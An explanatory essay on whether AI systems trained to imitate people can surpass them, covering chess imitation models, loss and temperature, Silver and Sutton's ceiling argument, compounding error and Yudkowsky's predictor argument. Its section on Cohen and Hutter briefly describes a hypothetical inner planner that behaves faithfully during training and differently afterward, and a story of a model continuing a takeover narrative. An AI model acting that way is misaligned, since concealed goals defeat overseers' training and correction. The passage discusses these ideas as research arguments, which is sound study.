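# Can AI trained to imitate people exceed human ability, and why is the limit unknown?

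## What it means to imitate people, and what counts as exceeding them

Many AI systems learn by copying people. A chess program can learn by predicting the moves people played, and a language model begins by predicting the words people wrote. This is called imitation training, and the people whose moves, texts or judgments a system copies are called its teachers. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can outperform its teachers at a task, and about whether anyone could predict by how much.

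*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests this question in chess. It describes a program trained only on games from Lichess, an online chess site, between players rated up to 1000, which is weak play. The program received each game as a line of text with the moves and the result. It never received the rules or a view of the board, and no stronger player corrected it. At one setting for how it chose its moves, it became better than every player it learned from. A similar program trained on games between players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

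These ratings come from the Elo system or a close relative of it. Lichess uses Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a point. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 500 points gives about 95%. The formula can also be used to estimate a rating difference from results. When Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, played two versions of a chess engine against each other for 2,000 games, the stronger won 846, lost 223 and drew 931, a score of 65.6%, which corresponds to a lead of 112 points. The same paper puts weak players near 500 and the strongest humans near 3000. In the US Chess Federation, an intermediate player might have 1200 and a local champion 2100, according to *Increasing Skill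 Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), and online ratings run higher, so a player rated 1000 on Lichess is weaker than one rated 1000 by the federation.

### Copying a move, copying a word

Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 to predict human chess moves. For each prediction, the input is the current position, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings. A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for every move. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the move the person actually played, and repeats this over a vast number of positions.

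Imitation training does not take into account how good a move is. If a weak player gave away the queen, training makes giving away the queen more probable in similar positions. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe the objective of Maia-2, Maia-3's predecessor, as matching human play at a given level, including mistakes.

Text works the same way, with words or fragments of words (tokens) in place of moves. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model with a toy vocabulary of four words continues the opening "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the system picks one of these words, appends it and computes new probabilities for the next word. Training needs no human labels, because the text already contains the next word. This is called next-token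 prediction, and a language model with no other training is called a base model. The name "next-token prediction" describes how training scores a model, not what the model computes to make its prediction, as Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues at length. For example, predicting the next word well after "The square root of 4 is", another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, takes a little mathematics or a memory of the answer.

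The score is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever came next. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08 = 2.53. Training lowers the average loss over the whole record.

That average is lowest for a program that reproduces how often people play each move, including their blunders. Suppose 100 weak players reach the same position, and 60 play a sound move while 40 play a particular blunder. A program that assigns the two moves probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.67. A program that assigns the sound move 90% would play better chess, but its average loss is 0.98 because each of the 40 blunders adds a loss of 2.30. The loss can't reach zero when people play different moves in the same position. The move Maia-3 rated most likely matched the human's in 57.1% of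 884,049 test positions, which was a record. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for low and intermediate players levels off at around 50% because those players are so inconsistent.

A trained system gives each possible move or word a probability, and a setting called temperature usually controls how it chooses among them. The system divides its scores by the temperature before softmax turns them into probabilities. At temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. Near 0 the system always takes the likeliest option. This makes prose dull and repetitive, so developers usually sample when generating text, but it can help a great deal in chess. At temperature 1 the program in the example above blunders 40 times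 in 100, like its teachers, and near 0 it never blunders in that position. Low temperature favors the most common choice, so it helps only where most people choose well. If 60 of the 100 teachers had blundered, the program would blunder every time at a temperature near 0.

### Training on results, and search

Some strong systems combine imitation training with two other methods, reinforcement learning and search, and others use those methods without imitation. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring outcomes, such as a won game or a checked proof, regardless of whether the system resembles people. In self-play, those outcomes come from games the system plays against versions of itself. Search happens when the system is used, as it tries many continuations before choosing one.

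AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's top human player, learned first by imitating 100,000 games by top amateurs and then by playing against itself, Quanta Magazine (2017) reported. It also searched ahead during play. Its victory therefore doesn't show what imitation alone can do. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games and within three days had found strategies that human players had never discovered.

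Monroe and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because they trained one network design for two purposes. For the first, they trained it on human games, which produced Maia-3. For the second, they trained it to predict the moves that the engine Leela Chess Zero chose by search in games against itself. Versions of Leela with networks of this design won several tournaments in fields that included Stockfish, generally considered the strongest engine. The second network also learned by copying, with a cross-entropy-style objective, but it copied a search by a program already far above human level. Its strength is therefore evidence of how well copying can work, but not of whether human teachers set a limit.

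A chatbot is a base model with further training, which Jurafsky and Martin describe in two stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with suitable responses, again by cross-entropy, so this is still imitation. In preference alignment, people mark which of two responses they prefer, and the model trains by reinforcement learning or a similar method to produce the preferred kind. This second stage trains the model toward what people approve of, which may be better than anything they would have written, but their approval is still human opinion, unlike a won game or a checked proof.

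### Four standards of exceeding people

"Better than people" can mean several things. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, separates four of them. Let q be a question, a(q) its correct answer, ā(q) the system's answer and âᵢ(q) the answer of person i, one of n people. Let E stand for the average over all the questions. The system's error is then

$$S = E\left[(a(q)-\bar a(q))^2\right]$$

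and each standard compares S with a different human error:

- **The average person** (Cunningham's "weak" standard). The system's error is no larger than the errors of all the people, averaged: $S \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2]$
- **People's averaged answer** ("medium"). The people's answers go into one average first, and the system competes with that: $S \le E[(a(q)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat a_i(q))^2]$
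- **The best person overall** ("strong"): $S \le \min_i E[(a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2]$
- **The best person on each question** ("super-strong"). The opponent changes from question to question and is always whoever came closest: $S \le E[\min_i (a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2]$

Cunningham prints the last formula as taking the minimum before squaring, which would pick the person who overshot the most. Squaring first gives the error of the best human on each question, as the label describes.

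Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each estimate four quantities, and a system does too.

| Question | Correct | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Their average | Closest of the three | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 20 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 30 | 27 |
| 4 | 40 | 38 | 44 | 44 | 42 | 38 | 41 |
| **Average squared error** | | **9** | **9** | **6** | **4** | **1** | **5** |

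The three people have an average error of 8, so the system, with an error of 5, does better than the average person. It also does better than Chloe, the best of them overall, so a headline could truthfully call it better than every individual expert. But it does worse than the average of their answers, and much worse than whichever person was closest on each question.

The four tests have no fixed order of difficulty, and "super-strong" is not always the hardest. With squared error, the averaged answer is never worse than the average person, but Cunningham notes that it cannot be ranked in general against the best person overall. If Ana were right on every question while the other two guessed far too high, their guesses would pull the average away from the right answer, and Ana would be harder to beat. The averaged answer can even beat the closest person on each question. If two people miss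 by +4 and −4, their average is exactly right.

Only the last standard requires a system to come closer on some question than any of the three people did. A system that always repeated the answer of whichever person knew most would score 1 in the table, equal to that standard, and would need a lower score to exceed it. Cunningham argues that an imitator can pass the other three standards by cancelling noise and combining specialists, but needs some further mechanism to pass the last. Zhang and colleagues use the third standard, defining "transcendence" as a higher average reward than the best single expert in the training data.

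All four formulas contain a(q), the correct answer, so they need an independent ground truth, an answer that the world or a proof determines. In chess, the result of the game provides one. If the answer key is a set of human labels, a system that correctly disagreed with the labellers would lose marks.

A system's test results also depend on the setting in which it is tested. Jiao and colleagues took positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to imitate a low-rated player but finds the best move when set to imitate a high-rated one. When they retrained only the network's final layer, accuracy in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the network already had the knowledge it needed when it was playing badly. But Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so this does not show that a system trained only on weak players has a hidden ability to play strong chess.

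### Where the positions part

The standard view, as stated in the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), is that an imitating system is generally not intended to outperform its expert. This describes only the system's aim. The chess program with weak teachers had the same aim and still outperformed them.

There are three positions on whether systems trained to imitate people can exceed them. Some hold that imitation limits a system to human ability, because it cannot learn what people have not found from a record of what people did. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent researchers in reinforcement learning, argue along these lines in an essay that Crouse (2025) reported on in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* Others hold that learning to predict people does not impose this limit, because a text can be harder to predict than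 it was to write, as *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues. A third view is that nobody can know the limit in advance, because it depends on the combination of data, system and task, and because many tests use human answers as the key and so could not show when a system had passed people.

Much of the disagreement is about what the human record contains. It may hold only what the people who wrote it knew, or also regularities in the world that they recorded without noticing. People also disagree about how copying affects errors. Scattered mistakes can cancel out, while mistakes that most people share survive and may become more entrenched. A third disagreement is about what later training adds. When a language model first imitates people and then trains on results, its best work may come from either stage, and AlphaGo Zero reached its level without any human games.

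## The case that imitation sets a ceiling

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave several reasons for training AlphaGo Zero without human games. They wrote that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even reliable data "may impose a ceiling" on the systems that learn from it. They raised the ceiling in only one hedged sentence of the introduction, but AlphaGo Zero did go on to beat a version of its own network that had learned to predict expert moves. Eight years later, David Silver, who led that paper, and Richard Sutton expanded the remark into a general claim about AI.

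### What the human record leaves out

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but, by itself, likely cannot reach superhuman intelligence in many important areas. One of their reasons is that in mathematics, coding and science, AI developers have used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will. This shortage would explain why progress slows, but not why it should stop at human level.

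The other, more relevant part concerns content. Theorems that nobody has proved and technologies that nobody has invented are not in the record. Silver and Sutton conclude that existing human data cannot capture such insights. That doesn't seem to me to follow, because an unproved theorem may still follow from axioms found in textbooks. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof checker. Silver and Sutton credit the trial and error with taking it beyond the human proofs.

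Silver and Sutton use the word "ceiling" mainly for systems that people judge, as in the preference stage of training a chatbot, where an expert rates answers before anyone has tried them. If a strategy is better than the expert realises, the expert marks it down and the system learns to avoid it. They call this ceiling "impenetrable", though they say only that this kind of judging usually leads to one. They want to use grounded rewards instead, which come from consequences. An expert who grades a cake recipe by reading it has prejudged the cake, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted has given a grounded reward. Human opinion can therefore still serve as a training signal if it comes after the result.

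Silver and Sutton also worry that an imitator would inherit its teachers' way of thinking. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from one explanation to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments. Without that contact with the world, Silver and Sutton write, a system becomes an echo chamber of what people already know. This history is fair evidence that people needed experiments, but it's weaker evidence that a system able to read every observation of its day at once would need them, since no person has ever been in that position.

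In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Sutton on whether language models could be a foundation for better systems. Sutton answered that they mimic people. He argued that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that nothing that happens after they produce an answer changes them. In his view, they have no goal, so no answer is right or wrong for them, and there is no ground truth for checking what they have learned.

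Patel objected that language models do make predictions, since training checks each predicted token against the one that comes next. Sutton replied that the next token only shows the model what it should say, not how the world responds when it says it. I think Patel's better objection was that a system can only learn from success if it sometimes succeeds, and imitation gets it to that point. By the time they spoke, a language model with further training had already won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main mathematics contest for school students. Sutton conceded that mathematics is different, because finding a proof is a real goal and reaching it requires no facts about the physical world. He also conceded that starting from human knowledge does not have to be a mistake, but said that in practice it always has been, and guessed that researchers get locked into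 the approach.

Given those concessions, his position allows that a system could start by imitating people and still surpass them in mathematics after training on results. He objects to imitation alone, and to imitation as a starting point in the empirical world. Patel later wrote that he sees the two kinds of learning as continuous and complementary.

Both men have since staked their careers on the claim. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, which, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* (2026), aims to build a superintelligence that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. By September investors valued the company at $5 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that it planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton founded Oak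 Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, a milder judgment than calling them a dead end. He and Javed also reject synthetic data, which is training material generated by a program. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a system has to keep learning from the real one. Silver and Sutton now have a financial interest in being right, and the money they have raised shows only that investors find the idea plausible.

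### Imitation without innovation

The psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik reached a similar view by studying children. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), they argue that a language model is best understood as a cultural technology, like writing or a library, rather than as an individual mind. It passes on what people have already found out. A culture also needs innovation, which they define as getting new knowledge from the world itself. Sutton told Patel that imitation is not a basic way animals learn and is only a small addition in people, but Yiu and colleagues cite evidence that even infants copy others, and do so selectively, leaving out actions that look like mistakes. They agree with Sutton that copying is useless unless someone finds things out first.

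The researchers tested the idea with everyday objects. In one problem, a person has to hold a hot cup of coffee without the usual cardboard sleeve. The choices are a coffee lid, which people associate with the sleeve but which doesn't help, a plant pot, which looks nothing like a sleeve but would do its job, and a succulent, which is irrelevant. As a control, the researchers also asked which of the objects goes best with the sleeve. The correct answer is the lid, and association is enough to find it. They put the same questions to five language models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Claude. The preprint reports people's scores, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* reports the range of the models' scores.

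| | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that could do its job |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Five language models, lowest to highest | 59% to 83% | 8% to 75% |

The models came close to people on the first task and did much worse on the second. Yiu and colleagues suggest that large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of invention. But all five models had learned mainly by predicting text, so the spread in their scores, from 8% to 75%, must come from something else, such as the size of the model or its later training. The best model was only about ten points behind the children. The models also date from early 2023, and later ones have long since overtaken them. Yiu and colleagues left room for such progress in the preprint's title, which refers to what children can do that models "cannot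 (yet)".

A second experiment used a virtual machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it, sometimes singly and sometimes in combination. The machine and the word are both invented, so nobody could have read about them. Four-year-olds played with the blocks and worked out which ones were blickets. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, including GPT and Google's PaLM, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models struggled. Programs that used reinforcement learning, the method that Silver and Sutton recommend, also struggled, so it is hard to attribute the failure to imitation. Because the models did worse than four-year-olds, any limit these tests show is below human level, and it concerns learning from a few observations of something new.

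### Why a perfect copy scores the average

Zhang and colleagues give the most exact version of the claim, proving that in one idealised setting an imitator can't beat its teachers. They then explain how their own chess program, the best-known example of an imitator beating its teachers, was able to do so.

Suppose there are k teachers. Teacher i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). For each question in the training data, one teacher is drawn at random, with equal chances, and supplies the answer. The mix of answers in the data is then the average of the teachers:

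$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

A perfect imitator f̂ reproduces the frequencies in its data, so it is equal to this average. Now let r(x, y) be the score for giving answer y to question x, and let R(f) be the expected score of a system or person f over some set of test questions. An expected score is a sum of scores weighted by probabilities. If the probabilities are an average, then the expected score is the same average:

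$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so the imitator cannot beat the best teacher. This is the paper's Proposition 1.

Suppose two teachers each answer about 500 of 1,000 questions, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 50%. The first gets 350 right and the second 250, so 600 of the answers in the data are right. A perfect imitator would be right 60% of the time, which is better than the weaker teacher but worse than the stronger one, and more data of the same kind would not help. The result also holds when answers are scored by the size of their error. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, a system that picked one of their answers at random would have an average error of 8, against 6 for Chloe. Their averaged answer has an error of 4, but to match it the system would have to report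 the average itself, which may be an answer none of them gave.

The proof depends on its assumptions, and real systems depart from most of them.

- The imitator has infinite data and can represent any pattern of answers. A real system has neither advantage. That usually makes it a worse copy, but a worse copy is not always a worse player, since a program may fail to pick up its teachers' stranger mistakes.
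- The teachers are assigned to questions at random. In life people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. If a test has equal numbers of both, each of them scores 70%, and so does an imitator trained on random assignments. If each of them answers only the questions in their own field, the data is 90% right and so is the imitator, which then beats both. Zhang and colleagues say that dropping this assumption may allow an imitator to surpass its teachers, and leave the analysis for later work.
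- The system answers at temperature 1. The chess program escaped the limit by using a temperature near 0.

Using Proposition 1 to prove that imitation has a ceiling therefore requires showing that these conditions roughly hold. They nearly hold for a chess program that is trained on players of similar strength and samples its moves at temperature 1. But the second condition clearly fails for a language model trained on text by specialists in thousands of fields.

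Still, Zhang and colleagues say that the gain from low temperature comes from removing errors, and that it is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. Someone who thinks imitation sets a ceiling can therefore accept the chess result and raise the ceiling slightly, from the level of the best teacher to the best the teachers could do without mistakes.

### Mistakes that compound

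Proposition 1 also assumes that every situation the system will face can turn up in its training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that this stops being realistic in chess after about move 15, because there are too many possible games for recorded games to cover. Many tasks have the same problem, and it is worse in long tasks because the system's own actions determine which situations it faces next.

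A program can learn to steer a car by copying careful drivers. Careful drivers rarely get close to the edge of the road, so its training data has few examples of how to get back from there. A small steering error takes the program toward the edge, where it has less to copy and is more likely to make another error that takes it further out. Researchers call this compounding error. It suggests that an imitator should do worse than the people it copies, and worse still on long tasks.

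Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classical bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let a task have T steps, each of which can cost between 0 and 1. Suppose that in the situations its teacher meets, the copier departs from the teacher with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, one departure leaves it lost for the rest of the task. A slip at the first step then costs up to T, a slip at the second up to T − 1, and a slip at the last step up to 1. Multiplying each cost by ε and adding them up gives

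$$\varepsilon T+\varepsilon (T-1)+\dots+\varepsilon=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;\varepsilon T^2$$

If the copier slips once in 1,000 steps, the sum is about 5 on a task of 100 steps and about 20 on a task of 200. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the possible loss. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to slip, and the other from the number of steps each slip can spoil.

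Later work softened this in two ways. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described a procedure in which the program acts, the teacher says what they would have done in the situations the program reached, and those answers join the training data. The program then has examples of recovery, and where recovery from a slip is possible, the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². This needs a teacher who can respond to new situations, so it can't be done with old text alone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, showed that even without such a teacher, training with cross-entropy need not require more examples as the task gets longer. This holds if the total score stays within a fixed range, as it does when a game is won or lost regardless of the number of moves, and if the range of behaviour to choose from is not too complicated.

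The classical bound is also a worst case, and it assumes a teacher who rarely gets into trouble. Weak chess players get into trouble constantly, so their games include many examples of what people do after a blunder. The chess program trained on weak players' games reached positions that nobody in its data had reached, and still outperformed those players. Compounding error can make a copier worse than its teachers, but it doesn't determine how well a copier would do if it avoided the problem.

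### A good enough imitator does what people do

The last argument supposes that imitation succeeds completely. Cohen and Hutter use it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* to argue that advanced imitators would be unlikely to cause human extinction. They observe that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept everyone's death. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Imitation training pushes a system toward being indistinguishable from people, so a more capable learner should be less likely to do this.

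Cohen and Hutter are concerned with safety, but the same reasoning applies to ability. If no person could produce a certain plan or proof, a perfect imitator of people would not produce it either, because doing so would distinguish it from a person. They then answer six arguments that other writers have made against their view, some of which directly concern this limit on ability.

In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger suggested that a system trained to imitate people might shift from human behaviour to the best possible behaviour. Learning systems tend to favour simple rules that fit their data, and "do X as well as possible" can be a simpler rule than "do X the way a person would". If the human record in some area looks like skilled performance, the system may learn to perform well there and go on to surpass people. Cohen and Hutter answer that a learner has to explain its whole record,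 and that people's actions fall visibly short of the best possible. A system able to plan perfectly would also be able to detect the difference. They accept that their answer would not cover a record made up only of optimal actions, but doubt that anyone could assemble one, since people in general cannot recognise which actions are optimal. I find this convincing for running a company or a country, but less so for arithmetic, where a table of correct sums is such a record and anyone can check it.

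In a 2022 short story, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, described a different route. A language model might come to treat its own output as a story about a superintelligence and continue it accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that the story's imagined author is still a person. People can write that a character takes over the world, but they can't write a plan that would actually work, so a system that imitates them wouldn't either. This argument assumes that the system makes the character only as clever as a human author could.

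Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made the related point in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person doing mathematics or planning has the ability to do mathematics or planning somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter do not dispute this. They say that the system needs the human kind of planning, which is decent but a bit lazy, and that having a planning routine does not mean that anything carries out its plans. Their reply does not settle whether imitation sets a ceiling, because somebody might later draw out the ability and use it in a way that no person would.

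The other three arguments concern a part of the system that might acquire goals of its own. The best known, adapted from 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that a planner inside the network might copy people faithfully during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then act differently afterward. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training such a planner would only approve the output of the part that does the copying. A part that always approved would work just as well, so they expect training to replace the planner. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and depends on the design of the network.

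Even if every reply succeeds, the conclusion applies only to systems that imitate people faithfully and do nothing else. Cohen and Hutter say that systems trained by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible are a different and much more dangerous case. The argument also did not apply to the chess program at its low temperature, which was not a faithful copy because anyone who counted its blunders could have told it apart from its teachers.

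## The case that predicting people has no human ceiling

When a person is writing down what happened, predicting their words means predicting the event. Such cases are an exception to Sutton's complaint that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Yudkowsky built an argument on cases like this in an April 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, where "GPT" means a language model trained by next-token prediction. He was answering people who reason that training on human text will not produce abilities humans lack, because copying the text doesn't require them. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had heard skilled Google engineers say that even a huge network must stop at human level, because the internet is at human level.

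The argument is that some text records things its author could not have predicted, and a model must be more capable than the author to give such text a high probability. Next-token prediction rewards high probability on all text, so it keeps rewarding improvement after a model has matched the people who wrote the text.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky's first example is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Suppose one line reads "3233, 53, 61", with the smaller factor first. The person who made the list picked 53 and 61 and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right gets 3233 first and has to give probabilities for the next number. If it divides 3233 by each prime in turn, starting from 2, it finds a factor on the sixteenth try, 53.

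A model can also narrow down the answer without factoring 3233. If it knows only that a two-digit prime comes next, it has 21 candidates. The smaller factor can't be above 57, the approximate square root of 3233, or below 34, because the larger factor is at most 97. A model that uses these limits has five candidates left (37, 41, 43, 47 and 53). If each number counts as one token, the losses are as follows.

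| What the model does | Probability it gives to 53 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Puts 90% on 47 and spreads the rest over the other two-digit primes | 0.5% | 5.30 |
| Spreads its probability evenly over all 21 two-digit primes | 4.8% | 3.04 |
| Spreads it over the five primes of a possible size | 20% | 1.61 |
| Factors the number | 100% | 0 |

A patient person could also reach the bottom row with primes this small. A computer can still instantly multiply primes that are hundreds of digits long, but factoring the product is so hard that RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on that difficulty for its security. Yudkowsky accepts that no GPT will predict factors of that size. He uses the example to show that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it.

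The example depends on the order of the numbers. If the list gave the factors first, the model would only have to multiply. Tom Shlomi, another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that text often states an outcome before the details that produced it, so a model reading in order has to predict the details from the outcome.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with hash functions, which scramble a text into a short code that is very hard to reverse. Somebody who has a text can compute its code and post the code before the text. To predict that page, a program has to recover the text its author chose from the code alone. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a looser kind of imitation, in which a program learns to produce fakes that a second network can't tell from real examples. That program could choose any text, hash it and print the code first. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher,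 replied that faking is even harder than prediction if the faker has to continue a text that somebody else began, presumably because the faker has to commit to one answer while a predictor can hedge with probabilities.

Predicting records of observations matters more than predicting lists of primes or hashes. Yudkowsky mentions the results sections of scientific papers and news reports of events that nobody foresaw. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a hospital report. A patient has developed confusion and tremors, and the report continues "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The doctor had the lab result and copied it down, but a model has to guess it from the symptoms. If the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal"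 20%, and the report says "normal", its loss is 1.61, compared with 0.36 if the report had said "elevated". Once a model has learned how such reports usually read, further gains have to come from predicting what happens to patients.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares in which doctors write up cases of a new disease they don't understand. A weak model predicting the text of these reports fills in "fever" after "cough" because the words often occur together. A model that keeps improving at the task eventually needs something like a theory of the disease, even though the doctors never had one.

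The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets. He never found the laws behind them, but Johannes Kepler later used his data to discover that planets move in ellipses. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* imagines an AI that has read only texts written up to 1601, has never heard of Brahe, and has to predict each entry in his journal. Predicting when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky would lower the AI's loss, so training would strengthen whatever parts of it could work out how planets move, which Brahe himself could not do.

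The example is a good answer to the claim that a record contains only what its author knew. It is weaker evidence of what the AI would learn, because training rewards accurate predictions of positions, whether or not the theory behind them is right. Astronomers before Kepler predicted the reversals of Mars fairly well with combinations of circles, and an AI might learn a similar method. Only the remaining errors would push it toward Kepler's ellipses, and only if the journal was accurate enough to reveal them.

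### Records that no person produced

An earlier forum post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, argues that to predict text perfectly, a model would have to capture everything that caused the text, including the world the writers were observing. It suggests thinking of the internet as written by the whole universe, with humans as the parts that touch the keyboard. The post is responding to the view that a model could predict human text just by modelling the humans. On that view, a model could predict the text without the genome of the next pandemic virus, because nobody knows that genome and so it won't appear in the text.

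The post uses chess as an example. The internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, and a model that could play at Stockfish's level would predict them better, even if people typed them in. The post claims only that human authorship of the text doesn't prevent a language model from learning to play that well, though the model's design might. The example doesn't quite show a model outperforming what it imitates, because in these games it imitates Stockfish.

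On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called titotal argued that a future GPT trained on every human chess game, but no engine games, would model the psychology of a player like Magnus Carlsen and lose badly to Stockfish. Shlomi replied that some game records name the winner before listing the moves. If the header said that White wins, he argued, a good enough predictor would have to produce winning play for White, and that play could be superhuman.

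The header saying that White won would help less than Shlomi suggested. Suppose that in some position human players choose a routine move in 90 games out of 100 and win 45 of those, and choose a sharper move in the other 10 and win 8. The sharper move occurs in 8 of White's 53 wins, so the header raises its probability only from 10% to 15%. At a temperature near 0 the model would still play the routine move. But the sharper move's probability rises with the header because it wins more often. Someone who used the model to compare moves this way could choose better than the human players did, as long as the human games contained enough evidence about each move. titotal conceded that a GPT might one day beat the best human by recognising what winning games look like, but thought that prediction was a very inefficient way to get there. At the time, GPT models were still making illegal moves.

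### Copying exactly and playing better

Yudkowsky has also argued that copying someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. His example is Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. A program could beat Shusaku by playing in many different ways, but there is hardly more than one way to play so much like him that a scholar could not tell the difference, because the program has to match his strength, habits and characteristic mistakes together. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because that would take the calculator's skill at arithmetic on top of the person's own abilities.

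Cohen and Hutter hold that a perfect imitator would do only what people do. Yudkowsky can accept this and still say that the imitator has more ability than it displays. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors that person will make and act them out on stage, without necessarily being error-prone herself.

Both comparisons describe an imitator that has finished learning, but a real one is always still learning. It may pick up a player's favourite openings long before it picks up the player's strength, since cross-entropy rewards learning either. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu asks whether a model trained on human data would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output mirrored people's. habryka strongly predicts that it would develop many vastly superhuman capabilities,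 such as knowing more facts than anyone alive, predicting text better and writing code faster. These are advantages of memory and speed, some of which computers had long before language models, and none is the kind of insight that Silver and Sutton say is missing from the record. The same exchange also covers a weakness of such models. People learn from feedback on long stretches of their own thinking, so they come to avoid the places where they go wrong, whereas a model that goes off track at some point in a task will do so every time.

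### A hard task does not make an able system

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wrote the longest criticism of the essay. He agreed with its conclusion that next-token prediction does not cap a model at human level, but thought that several steps of the argument were wrong. Yudkowsky had called it a "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit replied that part of what brains do is reduce their errors in predicting their own sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. To do it perfectly, a person would have to understand everything in the observable universe that anyone can understand.

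Astral Codex Ten describes the neuroscience theory behind this comparison, predictive coding, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its next sensation and adjusts its connections toward whatever would have predicted it best. If that is right, people spend their lives training on a prediction task with no ceiling and end up with human ability. Kulveit argued that brains and GPTs differ in their data, design and resources, and that these differences determine how capable each becomes.

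Yudkowsky answered that he meant human abilities are not enough to do the GPT's task, and that he had not compared the two tasks at their hardest. Kulveit thought this was still uninformative without specifying how well each task must be done. A person could not predict internet text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 could not live as a typical human, so neither task is simply harder. A phone can remember a random number 50,000 digits long, but nobody concludes that the phone is more intelligent than its owner.

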